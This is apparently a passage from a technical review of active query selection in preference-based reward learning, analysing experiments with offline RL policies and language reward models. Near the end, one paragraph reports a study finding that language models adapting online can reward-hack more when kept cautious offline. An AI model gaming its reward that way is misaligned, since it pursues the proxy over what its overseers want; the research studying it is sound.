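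In tests on human preferences between language-model responses, Zhao and Jun trained only the final linear layer of the reward model, requested 50 labels per round, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The simpler algorithm predicted held-out preferences more accurately than the five alternatives, which included random selection and D-optimal design. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly. Choosing the pairs with predicted preference probabilities closest to 50% started slowly but almost caught up.

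They also used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight responses for each of 1,000 new prompts, and evaluated the choices with two other reward models. The results favoured the new algorithm over every alternative, but its lead over D-optimal design was small, and some confidence intervals included zero. They tested the more elaborate algorithm only on artificial data. It settled the order of more pairs than the alternatives did, but the budgets were about 10,000 and 20,000 answers for a pool of 100 pairs, or up to about 200 answers per pair. Zhao and Jun leave open how much the trained language model gains from better reward predictions.

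### When to stop

Experiments usually use a fixed query budget, which makes the labelling effort predictable and gives every method the same number of answers. But the designer has to set the budget before knowing how difficult the task is. In the study with 150 queries per task, about 80 of the driving queries and 50 of the throwing queries came after the behaviour already looked sensible.

The program can also stop when every remaining query's expected information gain is lower than its cost, which the designer sets. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık et al., 2020) tested this rule in four simulated tasks. The cost was a constant, minus the largest feature difference, plus the second largest. This gave a lower cost to pairs that differ mainly in one feature, because they may be easier to interpret. In every task, the rule stopped when the total gain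 minus the total cost was close to its maximum. But the constant was chosen so that queries stopped when learning levelled off for 100 simulated people whose true weights were known. With real people, the designer can't check whether the same constant is right.

The stopping point is sensitive to the information-gain threshold. In the Gaussian approximation, after n varied queries about m weights, the next query yields roughly m/(2n) nats. With 20 weights, the program stops after about 100 queries if the threshold is 0.1 nats, and after about 200 if it is 0.05.

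A low expected gain may also mean that the model is overconfident. If all the networks in an ensemble have the same error, their predictions match on every query and the program stops. Setting b too high has a similar effect. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on an accurate model of the person. Even with an accurate model, a surprising answer can make later questions more valuable. In the earlier example, such an answer raised the gain from 0.21 to 0.53 bits, but a threshold of 0.3 bits would have stopped the program before that answer.

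The designer can set aside some answered pairs, measure how often the reward model predicts them correctly, and stop when accuracy no longer improves. This check doesn't rely on the model's own confidence. The held-out pairs must be a random sample, because actively selected pairs are usually harder than the rest of the pool. They also use up part of the query budget. With 100 held-out answers and 75% accuracy, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points, so the check can't reliably detect an improvement of two points. Reducing the standard error to one point takes 1,875 answers. Accuracy also levels off below 100% if people make mistakes, and it can be high even when the pool provides little information about the weights.

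Another rule is to stop when Zhao and Jun's confidence interval for every pair's reward difference excludes zero. Under their assumptions, the intervals then give the correct order of each pair with the chosen probability. However, pairs with nearly equal rewards can require many answers. Suppose the pool has 100 pairs that each test a separate feature, and the permitted chance of error is 5%. Zhao and Jun's formula requires about 19,000 answers for a pair with a reward difference of 0.1, and with an exact tie the program might never stop. A designer could instead ignore differences below some size, at the risk of ordering those pairs wrongly.

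## Training a policy from the learned rewards

Predicting a person's answers is only useful if the learned reward function leads to good behaviour. Shin and colleagues tested their method, Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL), from the first question to a finished policy, using fixed recordings and no new trials in the environment.

### OPRL from start to finish

OPRL starts with a few random pairs of recorded segments, then follows the usual loop, choosing pairs by disagreement or information gain. One version uses an ensemble of seven networks, and the other runs a single network 30 times with dropout. Two steps remain after the budget runs out.

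1. Write a predicted reward next to every recorded transition, which consists of a state, the action taken there and the state that followed.
2. Train a policy on these transitions with an offline reinforcement learning algorithm.

Labeling the recorded transitions with learned rewards lets a few preference answers provide rewards for a large dataset. In one maze task, about 15 answers were used to label a million transitions.

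Training the policy is harder than in ordinary reinforcement learning because the program can't try anything out. If the policy favours an action that never appears in the recordings, its value is a guess, and no trial will correct it. Offline algorithms therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Shin and colleagues mostly used *advantage-weighted regression* (AWR), which imitates every recorded action with the weight

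exp((G − V(s)) / β),

where G is the total reward that followed the action in the recording, V(s) is the total reward usually obtained from that state, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. Suppose one recording turns left at a doorway and then collects a reward of 3, while another turns right and collects 1. With V(s) = 2 and β = 1, the weights are 2.72 and 0.37, so turning left counts about seven times as much.

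### When the wrong reward works just as well

If every reward is zero, G and V(s) are zero too, and every action has a weight of 1, so AWR imitates the recordings. If an expert made them, the resulting policy can be excellent even though the reward contains no information.

A constant reward has the same effect if all recordings are equally long. If some end early, even a constant reward carries information about the task. For example, recordings of a hopping robot can end when it falls, so a reward of +1 per step gives more weight to actions that kept it upright.

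Before comparing query methods, Shin and colleagues measured how much the rewards matter in 17 D4RL tasks by replacing all the true rewards with zeros or with the average reward in the recordings. With AWR, performance fell by less than 5%, by their measure, in ten of the 17 tasks. The table shows some of the scores for AWR and two other offline algorithms, BEAR and CQL. In the task names, "expert" and "medium" describe the skill of the policy that made the recordings, and "medium-replay" means that several policies made them.

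| Task | Algorithm | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-expert | BEAR | 11,329 | 11,269 | 10,628 |
| Hopper-medium | AWR | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | AWR | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | CQL | 5,603 | 1,145 | −512 |
| Maze2D-Medium | AWR | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |
| Maze2D-Medium | BEAR | 18.6 | 29.8 | 22.5 |

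A good score on the first three rows would not be evidence that a method had learned the right reward. The rewards mattered in the maze with AWR because the recordings are of a robot travelling to random places, so imitating them doesn't lead to any particular goal. But with the same recordings, a good reward can matter for one algorithm and not for another, as the rows for HalfCheetah-medium-replay and Maze2D-Medium show.

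Policies trained on wrong rewards can outperform the policy that made the recordings, so imitation doesn't fully explain these results. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the better performance to two causes that work together. Offline algorithms penalise actions that lead away from the recorded data, so the policy learns to stay within it in the long run. In many datasets, staying within the data also means doing well, because recordings of failures stop early.

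One example is a small grid that contains lava and a key, which is the goal. Recordings that touch the lava stop at once, while a robot that reaches the key can stay there forever. An algorithm that assumes the worst about anything unrecorded learned to go to the key whether the rewards were all zero, random, or even the true rewards with their signs reversed, but plain imitation failed.

Li and colleagues then trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms. Policies trained on wrong rewards often performed well on the hopping and walking robots, whose recordings end when the robot falls. On HalfCheetah, whose recordings all last 1,000 steps, they mostly did no better than imitation. They also did worse when several different policies had made the recordings, because there were then many ways to stay within the data, some of them bad. Varied recordings in a pool help the learner identify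 the reward, but they also make the policy more sensitive to errors in it.

### Which tasks could test the queries

Shin and colleagues kept the tasks in which losing the true reward hurt AWR. They took the gap between the score with the true reward and the best score without it, and divided it by the gap to the worst score without it. The scores without it included those of a random policy. They set the threshold at 20%, which left five tasks:

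- two mazes, Maze2D-Umaze (87%) and the larger Maze2D-Medium (86%);
- Flow Merge, which controls traffic where a road joins a highway (58%);
- Kitchen-complete, in which a robot arm handles objects in a kitchen (25%);
- HalfCheetah-random, with recordings of a randomly controlled running robot (20%).

HalfCheetah-random is a weak test because it only just qualified and because AWR does poorly on it even with the true reward. With that reward, AWR scored 11 and CQL scored 3,141. A method can therefore match AWR's score and still produce a robot that hardly runs.

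### Chosen queries against random ones

A computer answered each query by choosing the segment with the higher true reward. In the mazes, the program started with five random pairs and added one per round, for five rounds in the small maze and ten in the larger one. On HalfCheetah-random, it started with 50 pairs and added ten in each of 15 rounds. The scores below are averages over three runs, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

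| Task | Random | Disagreement, ensemble | Disagreement, dropout | Information gain, ensemble | Information gain, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 88.0 | 89.2 | 61.3 |
| Maze2D-Medium | 71.6 | 86.4 | 52.6 | 71.0 | 44.4 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 96.1 | 113.7 | 84.4 | 100.6 | 91.7 |
| Flow Merge | 110.1 | 89.0 | 86.2 | 92.1 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen-complete | 79.6 | 105.0 | 48.5 | 158.8 | 65.4 |

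Ensemble disagreement beat random selection on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, Flow Merge, random selection scored 21 points higher, although Shin and colleagues write in their discussion that ensemble disagreement did better on all five. Dropout usually did worse than random selection.

Three runs are too few to make these gaps reliable, and the paper gives no ranges for them. It also reports averages that are less sensitive to outliers because the middle run gets two thirds of the weight. With these averages, disagreement's lead over random selection on Maze2D-Medium shrinks from 14.8 points to 0.8 (91.4 against 90.6), so one poor run with random queries probably caused most of the original gap. On Maze2D-Umaze, the lead falls from 15.3 points to 6.7. On HalfCheetah-random, the original lead of 17.6 points equals about 52 points of actual return, in a task where CQL reached 3,141.

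Some evidence suggests a more general advantage for disagreement. Shin and colleagues also ran the comparison on 11 tasks that they had ruled out as tests of reward learning. Disagreement had the higher average in 14 of the 16 tasks overall, although four of those leads were smaller than two points.

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues found a clearer benefit in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They counted how many answers each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale, and repeated each experiment six times. Their active version of OPRL queries the pair on which any two networks' predicted probabilities differ most.

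| Task | Random pairs | Most uncertain pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Small artificial problem | 32 ± 4 | 30 ± 4 |
| Grid world | 105 ± 11 | 66 ± 7 |
| Four connected rooms | 92 ± 7 | 53 ± 5 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 108 ± 9 | 71 ± 8 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Selection saved about a third or more of the answers on three tasks and almost none on the fourth. This fits the paper's theory, which bounds the policy's error by the sum of two terms. One comes from the reward, and choosing uncertain pairs can reduce it but may do no better than random choice on hard problems. The other comes from gaps in the recordings, and answers don't reduce it. If the recordings alone cause an error of 10 points, the formula implies that reducing the permitted total error from 20 points to 15 takes four times as many answers.

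Pace and colleagues also tried asking people about trajectories simulated with a model learned from the recordings. This method needed only 50 answers on HalfCheetah-random, but people judge simulated behaviour instead of real recordings.

### More accurate rewards and worse policies

The case for active selection is stronger when the reward model is judged by how well it predicts new answers. Shin and colleagues measured this on held-out pairs in six tasks. After ten rounds on HalfCheetah, accuracy was 94.2% with ensemble disagreement and 87.3% with random queries. In five of the six tasks, all four active methods gave more accurate predictions than the random baseline.

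Better predictions didn't reliably produce better policies, as the results for Maze2D-Medium after ten rounds show.

| Selection | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Policy score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.6% | 71.6 |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 78.3% | 86.4 |
| Ensemble, information gain | 82.4% | 71.0 |
| Dropout, disagreement | 79.5% | 52.6 |
| Dropout, information gain | 75.6% | 44.4 |

The most accurate model led to a policy no better than the one from random selection, and both dropout methods led to much worse policies despite their higher accuracy. On Flow Merge, the model trained with disagreement-based selection predicted more held-out answers correctly than the one trained with random selection (88.1% against 84.1%) but led to a worse policy. In the small maze after five rounds, the two models were equally accurate, but the policy from disagreement scored 15 points higher. With only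 three runs, noise may explain some of these mismatches. Similarly, in the PreferenceEKF experiments, models with large differences in predictive performance led to policies of about the same quality.

The gap also has a systematic cause, because held-out accuracy weights every pair equally while policy training favors the states with the highest predicted reward. Suppose a model predicts reward correctly everywhere in a maze except one rarely visited corner, where it predicts ten times the goal's reward. Few held-out pairs include the corner, so accuracy hardly falls, but the policy may go there and stay. A model could also be wrong about many pairs of equally useless segments and still lead the robot to the goal. Shin and colleagues suggest that mazes are especially hard for this kind of learning because the destination matters more than the path.

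### Changing the policy learner and the settings

The ranking of the query methods changed when Shin and colleagues replaced AWR with CQL, which lowers the estimated value of actions outside the recordings.

| Task, with CQL | Random | Disagreement, ensemble | Disagreement, dropout | Information gain, ensemble | Information gain, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 87.0 | 54.8 | 102.3 | 100.4 | 95.2 |
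| Maze2D-Medium | 41.1 | 33.1 | 1.6 | 115.4 | 34.5 |
| Hopper | 32.1 | 28.7 | 35.9 | 17.5 | 42.0 |

Ensemble disagreement had been the best method in both mazes with AWR, but it now did worse than random queries on all three tasks. OPRL chooses its queries before it trains the policy, so the policy learner can't have affected which queries it chose. Shin and colleagues suspect a complex interaction between the queries and the policy learner. Random variation between runs could also produce such reversals. Either way, the AWR results don't show that disagreement is the best way to choose queries in general.

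They also varied the number of initial queries and the number of queries per round on HalfCheetah-random. Selecting queries by disagreement beat random selection with 25, 50 and 100 initial queries, and its lead was largest with 50. They suggest that 25 answers are too few to train a useful ensemble, while 100 random answers are enough for a good reward model. Disagreement also beat random selection with five, ten and 20 queries per round. The unscaled returns were 31.1 against 10.0 with five queries per round, and 41.6 against 34.2 with ten.

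Shin and colleagues tested ensembles of three, seven and 14 networks on Hopper-medium. With disagreement, the policies scored 1,025, 1,116 and 1,100. With information gain, they scored 1,089, 1,092 and 1,129. All six scores are below the 1,193 that AWR scored with a constant reward, so the test gives little reason to prefer any particular size.

### Behaviour that no recording shows

Shin and colleagues also designed tasks in which the person wants behavior that no recording shows in full. In an open maze, the recordings showed a robot moving between random points. One of the researchers answered queries by preferring counter-clockwise movement, and the trained policy circled the maze continuously. Other policies traced a "2" or a "Z". Offline learning can produce such paths by joining pieces of different recordings where they pass through the same state. In another maze, 25 chosen queries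 were enough to teach the robot to take a longer route around a forbidden area.

The CartPole experiment used recordings of random control and trained three policies. One had to balance the pole, and the other two had to spin it, one clockwise and one counter-clockwise, while keeping the cart in view. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 200, in which the system did what the person wanted.

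| Behaviour | In the recordings | With the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning counter-clockwise | 72 | 190 |

These tasks avoid the problem with trivial rewards, because the same recordings led to opposite behaviours depending on the answers. They show that preferences can redirect old data to new purposes. Shin and colleagues report no results with random queries, however, so it is unclear from these tasks whether the choice of queries mattered.

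### Six people

In a user study, six people taught the robot a goal in Maze2D-Medium. Retraining the ensemble between questions would have kept them waiting, so each person answered 100 random queries in advance. Each method then learned from 15 of those answers, chosen at random or actively.

| Answers | Random | Ensemble, disagreement | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's, average of six | 119.75 | 117.25 | 134.6 |
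| All six people's combined | 122.5 | 122.6 | 134.6 |

The six individual scores for disagreement average 117.75, so the printed figure seems to be a mistake. Random selection still has the better average, and it did better for four of the six people. With the combined answers, the two methods tied.

Shin and colleagues explain the deficit by arguing that active selection needs a large pool. A pool of 600 removed the deficit, but a difference of 0.1 doesn't show that a larger pool would put active selection ahead. The scores also vary for other reasons. On the 100-point scale used earlier, random selection scored about 83 with these people's answers, compared with 71.6 with the computer's perfect answers. Human answers are unlikely to be better than perfect ones, so the difference suggests how much results can vary between experiments.

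All six people also taught the robot to circle the open maze. The study is good evidence that people can train useful policies this way, but it provides no evidence that choosing their questions actively helps.

### Averaging the distribution or acting cautiously

After the last answer, the program still has several reward functions. The simplest way to use them is to average their predictions. As with the linear rewards discussed earlier, this average is enough to find the policy with the highest expected reward, provided the functions are true samples from the posterior.

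*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains why unreliable estimates call for caution, using a choice among several options, some of which have hardly any data. Suppose one well-recorded route has a true reward of 1. Another 20 routes have a true reward of 0, but the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.8. The highest of those 20 estimates will typically be about 1.5, so a program that trusts the estimates will usually choose a worthless route. A cautious program instead compares *lower confidence bounds*, which are the estimates minus a margin for their uncertainty.

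An exact posterior would already correct for much of this, because it pulls poorly supported estimates towards the prior. The average of a few neural networks is not guaranteed to do this, so one reason for caution is to protect against a poor approximation of the posterior.

Pace and colleagues apply caution by training the policy on

R(s, a) − λ_R u_R(s, a) − λ_T u_T(s, a),

where R is the ensemble's average reward for action a in state s. The term u_R is the largest difference between any two networks' rewards, and u_T does the same for predictions of the next state. The two λs set the strength of each penalty. Suppose three networks give one action rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and another 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Averaging favours the first action, by 1 to 0.8. With λ_R = 0.5 and no uncertainty about the next state, the penalised rewards are 0 and 0.7, so the second wins. Disagreement thus has opposite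 effects at the two stages. It makes a pair worth asking about, but makes a state worth avoiding once the questions are over.

The penalty needs care because comparisons between segments of equal length can't fix the zero point of the reward. Two networks can agree on every comparison and still differ by 1 in every state, which would add to the uncertainty measured by u_R. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) handles a similar problem in a method without a separate reward model. It subtracts an average over recorded responses from each model's implied reward, then uses the lowest value in the ensemble.

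Neither approach helps when all the samples have the same error. This happened with Bayesian REX in Seaquest, where a penalty based on differences between the samples would not have revealed the idle policy.

### Testing caution

On a small artificial problem, Pace and colleagues found that their policy did worse without caution. But the danger there came from a state that the recordings didn't show how to reach, so the result supports caution about the environment more than about the reward.

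*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a different form of caution on simulated robot-arm tasks. It averages the rewards of two networks, trains a value function for each, and reduces the *discount factor*, which determines how much later rewards count, in the 30% of transitions where the value estimates vary most. Lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.7 for one transition reduces the weight of all later rewards by 30% instead of 1%. This is cautious only if the later rewards are positive, since discounting a future loss makes it look smaller.

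OPRIDE also chooses queries differently, favouring pairs of trajectories whose relative value is most uncertain. The table shows the published scores averaged over seven tasks, with ten queries per task.

| Queries | Treatment of uncertainty | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 45.8 |
| Random | Lower the reward | 46.6 |
| Random | Lower the discount factor | 58.1 |
| Disagreement | Lower the discount factor | 56.8 |
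| Relative value | Lower the discount factor | 83.5 |

Lowering the reward barely changed the average, because it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Lowering the discount factor helped more. Yang and colleagues report an average of 83.5 for lowering the discount factor and 46.6 for lowering the reward, but the second figure comes from random queries. When both methods use random queries, the averages are 58.1 and 46.6. The choice of queries made a bigger difference than lowering either the reward or the discount factor, although choosing queries by disagreement again did no better than choosing them at random.

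Yang and colleagues also repeated the test with uninformative rewards. Only 5% of their recordings came from a noisy version of a competent controller, and the rest came from a mostly random one, so they expected imitation to be less effective. A policy trained with zero reward everywhere still scored 81.9 on a task that involves pushing an object past a wall, compared with 102.2 for OPRIDE and 7.4 for OPRL. Zero rewards did better than OPRL on six of the seven tasks. With only ten answers, a learned reward can be worse than none, because it leads the policy away from behaviour that imitation would have copied. The comparison puts OPRL at a disadvantage, because it apparently chose only three of its queries and drew the other seven at random.

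The amount of caution also needs tuning. On a task where the arm picks objects from a bin, OPRIDE scored 71 when it lowered the discount factor for 10% of transitions, 93 for 30% and 73 for 50%. Yang and colleagues measured these scores by testing the policies in the simulator. A designer who has only recordings can't do that, and Pace and colleagues note that the right width for their confidence intervals can't be estimated either.

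Caution during offline training may also fail to prevent reward hacking in a policy that keeps learning online. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies language models that learn offline and then adapt online, using an ensemble of three reward models. It reports that keeping the policy closer to its starting point offline can make reward hacking worse online, when the model produces responses unlike those the reward models were trained on.

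## Selecting comparisons between language-model responses

Training a language model on preferences can take tens of thousands of comparisons. A program usually fits a reward model to people's choices between responses, then adjusts the language model to produce responses with higher predicted reward. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, calculate that 100,000 comparisons between summaries, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work. Active selection could save much of that time, but tests have produced conflicting results.

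### Prompts, responses and pairs

A query here consists of a prompt and two responses to it. If there are 10,000 prompts with 100 responses each, every prompt has 4,950 possible pairs, and the pool contains 49.5 million queries.

The program can choose the prompt and the pair of responses separately. The prompt determines which topics the reward model learns about, and the pair determines which differences between responses it learns about. Nearly all the responses to a prompt asking for the capital of France may be equivalent, so no pair is worth asking about. But responses to a prompt asking for medical advice may differ in accuracy, caution and length, and some pairs will be far more useful than others.

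In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues draw prompts at random and select only the pair of responses to compare. Gleave and Irving select from stored pairs, so choosing a pair also chooses its prompt. Muldrew and colleagues (2024) proposed selecting prompts first, then pairs of responses to those prompts.

The pool of response pairs can be fixed or regenerated. If the pool is fixed and its pairs already have answers, researchers can test selection methods without collecting new ones. They hide the answers and reveal each one when the program selects that pair, so every method chooses from the same pairs. But the program can't select responses outside the pool, and Gleave and Irving acknowledge that new pairs might be more informative than the stored ones.

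With a regenerated pool, the current language model writes new responses in every round, so the person judges the kind of text the model now produces. This avoids the problem Christiano and colleagues had when all their clips came from an untrained policy. However, the comparison with random selection becomes harder to interpret, because after the first update the active learner and the random learner have different language models, which generate different pools. Dwaracherla and colleagues avoid this by generating new responses for each prompt with a language model that never changes.

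### Uncertainty over a language reward model

A language reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new last layer that outputs one number. It can have billions of weights, so researchers share most of the network and represent uncertainty over a small part of it. *RewardUQ* compares four ways of doing this.

| Method | What varies between the sampled reward functions | Samples |
|---|---|---|
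| Ensemble of heads | A small network on top of a frozen language model | 20 |
| Ensemble of adapters | Small additions to the layers of the language model | 8 |
| Dropout | Which inputs to the last layer the program switches off | 20 |
| Last-layer Laplace approximation | The weights of one linear layer | None needed |

In an ensemble of heads, the frozen language model turns the prompt and response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises the text. The program computes the embedding once and passes it to all 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units, so the ensemble takes little more computation than a single reward model. But if the embedding omits something that people care about, every head omits it too, as with the frozen features of Bayesian REX.

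An adapter changes how the language model itself processes the text. The usual kind, called LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large frozen one. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable weights, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Each adapter produces its own embedding, so the program must run the whole language model once per ensemble member.

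*RewardUQ* uses the Laplace approximation described earlier for last layers but leaves out the factor p(1 − p), so the program can update the matrix after each answer instead of recomputing the whole sum. The spread then depends only on which pairs the program has asked about, so an answer that contradicts a strong prediction reduces the uncertainty as much as one that confirms it.

Dwaracherla and colleagues use an *epistemic neural network*, which takes a random index as an extra input. Each value of the index gives a different reward function, so drawing several values works like sampling from a posterior. During training, a penalty keeps the weights close to their random starting values, which preserves differences between the sampled functions where the preference data don't determine the reward.

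Uncertainty about the reward of a single response is hard to interpret because comparisons can't fix the reward's zero point. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, point out that this zero point can differ between prompts for language models. Two heads can therefore give a response very different rewards and still predict exactly the same answers to comparisons.

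Measuring the spread of reward differences or of predicted answers avoids this problem, because the zero point cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. *RewardUQ* keeps a separate uncertainty for each response, but its ensembles are trained with a penalty that pulls rewards towards zero. Xu and colleagues instead train a model that takes both responses as input and outputs their reward difference.

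### What RewardUQ found

*RewardUQ* tests the four methods on language models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, but tests the adapters and dropout only up to 4 billion because they take more computation. The models start from either Qwen 3, a general-purpose family, or the Skywork reward models, which are versions of Qwen 3 already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The main training set has about 62,000 pairs, and two others have about 77,000 and 273,000. The test set is RewardBench, a standard collection of pairs that covers chat, safety and reasoning.

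Each method gives each response an interval, the predicted reward plus or minus a multiple of the uncertainty. A prediction is *confident* if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The metrics are the number of confident predictions that are right, the number that are wrong, ordinary accuracy, and calibration error.

A ranking score combines the counts:

score = C / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − W / ((1 − a) + 0.2a),

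where a is the accuracy, C is the share of all pairs with a confident correct prediction, and W is the share with a confident wrong one. Suppose a model is right on 80% of pairs, and half of its correct predictions and a fifth of its wrong ones are confident. Then C is 0.40 and W is 0.04, and the score is 0.365.

This score is an imperfect guide for active learning. A second model with the same accuracy that labels every prediction confident would score 0.397, even though its uncertainty estimates couldn't distinguish one query from another. *RewardUQ* limits this risk by requiring reasonable calibration when choosing each method's settings, and notes that the score involves trade-offs.

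No method was best throughout. The language model's size and starting point affected the results most. Starting from a Skywork reward model consistently improved accuracy and the share of confident correct predictions. The gains were largest for the ensemble of heads and the last-layer Laplace approximation, which depend on a fixed embedding. These two methods did worse than the adapters and dropout when they started from the general-purpose model. The Laplace approximation had the highest score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on the main training set. The ranking score rose less and less with model size, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in the larger models.

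*RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier work could have benefited from starting with a model already trained for reward prediction. In active learning, however, a model that has already learned from 26 million pairs may have less to learn from the next thousand, unless the new task or the people giving preferences differ from the earlier ones. The experiments don't measure this effect. *RewardUQ* doesn't select any queries or train any policies, so it shows which uncertainty estimates look better but not which ones reduce the number of answers needed.

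### Weak estimates in a fixed pool

Gleave and Irving ran one of the first tests of active selection for a language reward model. Their pool had 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and each selection method could reveal the answers to 4,096 of them. The reward models had 417 million weights. To build an ensemble, they copied a pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new random last layer, and trained all of that copy's layers on a different random half of the answers.

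They compared random selection with three active rules:

- Answer entropy, which selects pairs with predictions close to 50%.
- The variance of the ensemble's predicted probabilities.
- A form of Thompson sampling, which draws one ensemble member at random and selects the item to which it gives the highest reward.

Over five runs, none of the three significantly outperformed random selection in accuracy on new comparisons.

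As described earlier, answer entropy favours pairs that people themselves find hard to judge. Gleave and Irving note that the noise in people's answers varies greatly between pairs of summaries and is often large enough to hide the uncertainty that more answers could remove. The variance rule was meant to avoid this problem, so they investigated why it failed too.

They trained a reward model on all the human answers and treated its predictions as the truth. This gave them the exact probability of each answer, so they could calculate the ensemble's error on each pair. They ranked the pairs by the ensemble's variance and by its error, and the correlation between the two rankings was at most 0.36. Adding members or using a larger language model raised the correlation only modestly. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so good calibration was again not evidence that a model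 could find useful questions.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Staying close to that model lets a reward model learn from few answers, but it also leaves little room for the members to differ. They suggest pretraining several smaller language models or adding uncertainty during pretraining.

Their search method may also have contributed. For each query, the program drew 16 random pairs and took the one with the highest score. The chance that 16 random pairs include one from the best 1% of the pool is only 15%. If useful pairs were rare, the program usually had none to choose from, however well it scored them. Gleave and Irving also mention the possibility that the pairs in this pool are about equally informative, in which case no selection rule could help much.

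Melo and colleagues (2024) argue that selecting by disagreement alone picks redundant items, such as dozens of nearly identical prompts about cancelling a subscription. Their method, BAL-PM, uses an ensemble of heads and adds a term that rewards coverage of the space of prompts, so a prompt unlike the earlier ones can be selected even if the heads disagree less about it. BAL-PM has the same purpose as the methods for varied batches, but it measures variety in the prompts instead of in the feature differences between options.

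Later work shows that uncertainty estimates can be reliable for finding language models' errors in at least some conditions. Xu and colleagues trained a pairwise reward model on 6,766 human preference pairs and measured its uncertainty with a method that gives higher values to inputs far from the training data. They sent uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a slower and more accurate language model, and used the reward model for the rest. The table shows the accuracy when DeepSeek-R1 judged just over 40% of the pairs.

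| Test set | Reward model alone | Random pairs to DeepSeek-R1 | Uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 | All pairs to DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, selecting by uncertainty gave 86% of the possible improvement, compared with 36% for random selection. Selecting by uncertainty also usually did better when Xu and colleagues used the combined judgements to train a language model, but by smaller margins. On one benchmark, the win rate was 29.8% with uncertainty selection and 28.5% with random selection, with 17–18% of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1.

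Xu and colleagues' method differs from active learning because it never retrains the reward model on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Each answer only has to correct the prediction for its own pair, whereas an answer in active learning is useful only if it improves predictions for other pairs.

### Choosing from a hundred responses

Dwaracherla and colleagues report results much more favourable to active selection. In every round, their program draws 32 prompts at random and generates 100 responses to each with Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. It selects one pair of responses per prompt, asks a simulated person which they prefer, and then updates the reward model. The simulated person chooses using a separate reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and the Bradley-Terry formula.

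They compared four ways to select the pair.

1. *Passive exploration* takes two different responses at random, as most preference training does.
2. *Boltzmann exploration* uses a single reward model and draws two responses with probabilities proportional to exp(reward/τ). A low value of τ concentrates the choice on the highest predicted rewards.
3. *Infomax* selects the pair whose predicted answer varies most between samples of the epistemic neural network.
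4. *Double Thompson sampling* is the Thompson sampling described earlier, applied to the 100 responses. If both sampled reward functions select the same response, it draws the second function again, and after a fixed number of failures it picks the second response at random.

To measure progress, they used each learned reward model to choose the best of 100 new responses to each held-out prompt, and computed how often the simulated person would prefer that response to an ordinary Gemini Nano response. Double Thompson sampling reached high win rates with far fewer queries than passive exploration. It also beat infomax and Boltzmann exploration, which was the best method they found that used only a single reward estimate.

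Double Thompson sampling's advantage over Boltzmann exploration shows that the uncertainty estimates helped. Its advantage over infomax, which used the same kind of network, shows that the selection rule also mattered. Dwaracherla and colleagues explain that infomax may keep selecting a response for comparison after earlier answers have shown it to be poor. Double Thompson sampling concentrates on responses that might be the best.

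That suits the test well, because a reward model that picks the best of 100 responses only has to rank the top few correctly. A random pair of those responses includes the best one only 2% of the time, so passive exploration collects most of its answers about ordinary responses, whose exact order hardly affects the final choice. This is the same distinction as the one between learning the whole reward function and learning enough to make a good decision.

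The experiment may overstate the benefit with real people, because the simulated person follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the learner assumes, and also judges the final responses. Dwaracherla and colleagues gave the simulated person a much larger language model than the learner's so that its preferences would be harder to learn, but it still has one consistent reward function. The method also generates 100 responses per query, while passive exploration needs two. The extra responses are worthwhile if a person's answer costs more than generating them.

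### A last-layer posterior on a small model

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) combines Thompson sampling with the last-layer Laplace approximation. The method draws a reward function and takes the best response under it as the first of the pair. It chooses the second using a score that gives weight α to how strong a response seems and weight 1 − α to how uncertain its comparison with the first is.

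The experiment used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to generate responses during training to prompts from a fixed dataset. Another reward model answered the queries. The baseline used two random responses. After 1,400 answers, the baseline's accuracy on new pairs was 56.1%. All five settings of α scored higher, between 57.7% and 59.7%. The best setting, α = 0.5, led the baseline by 3.6 points, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.2 points over three runs.

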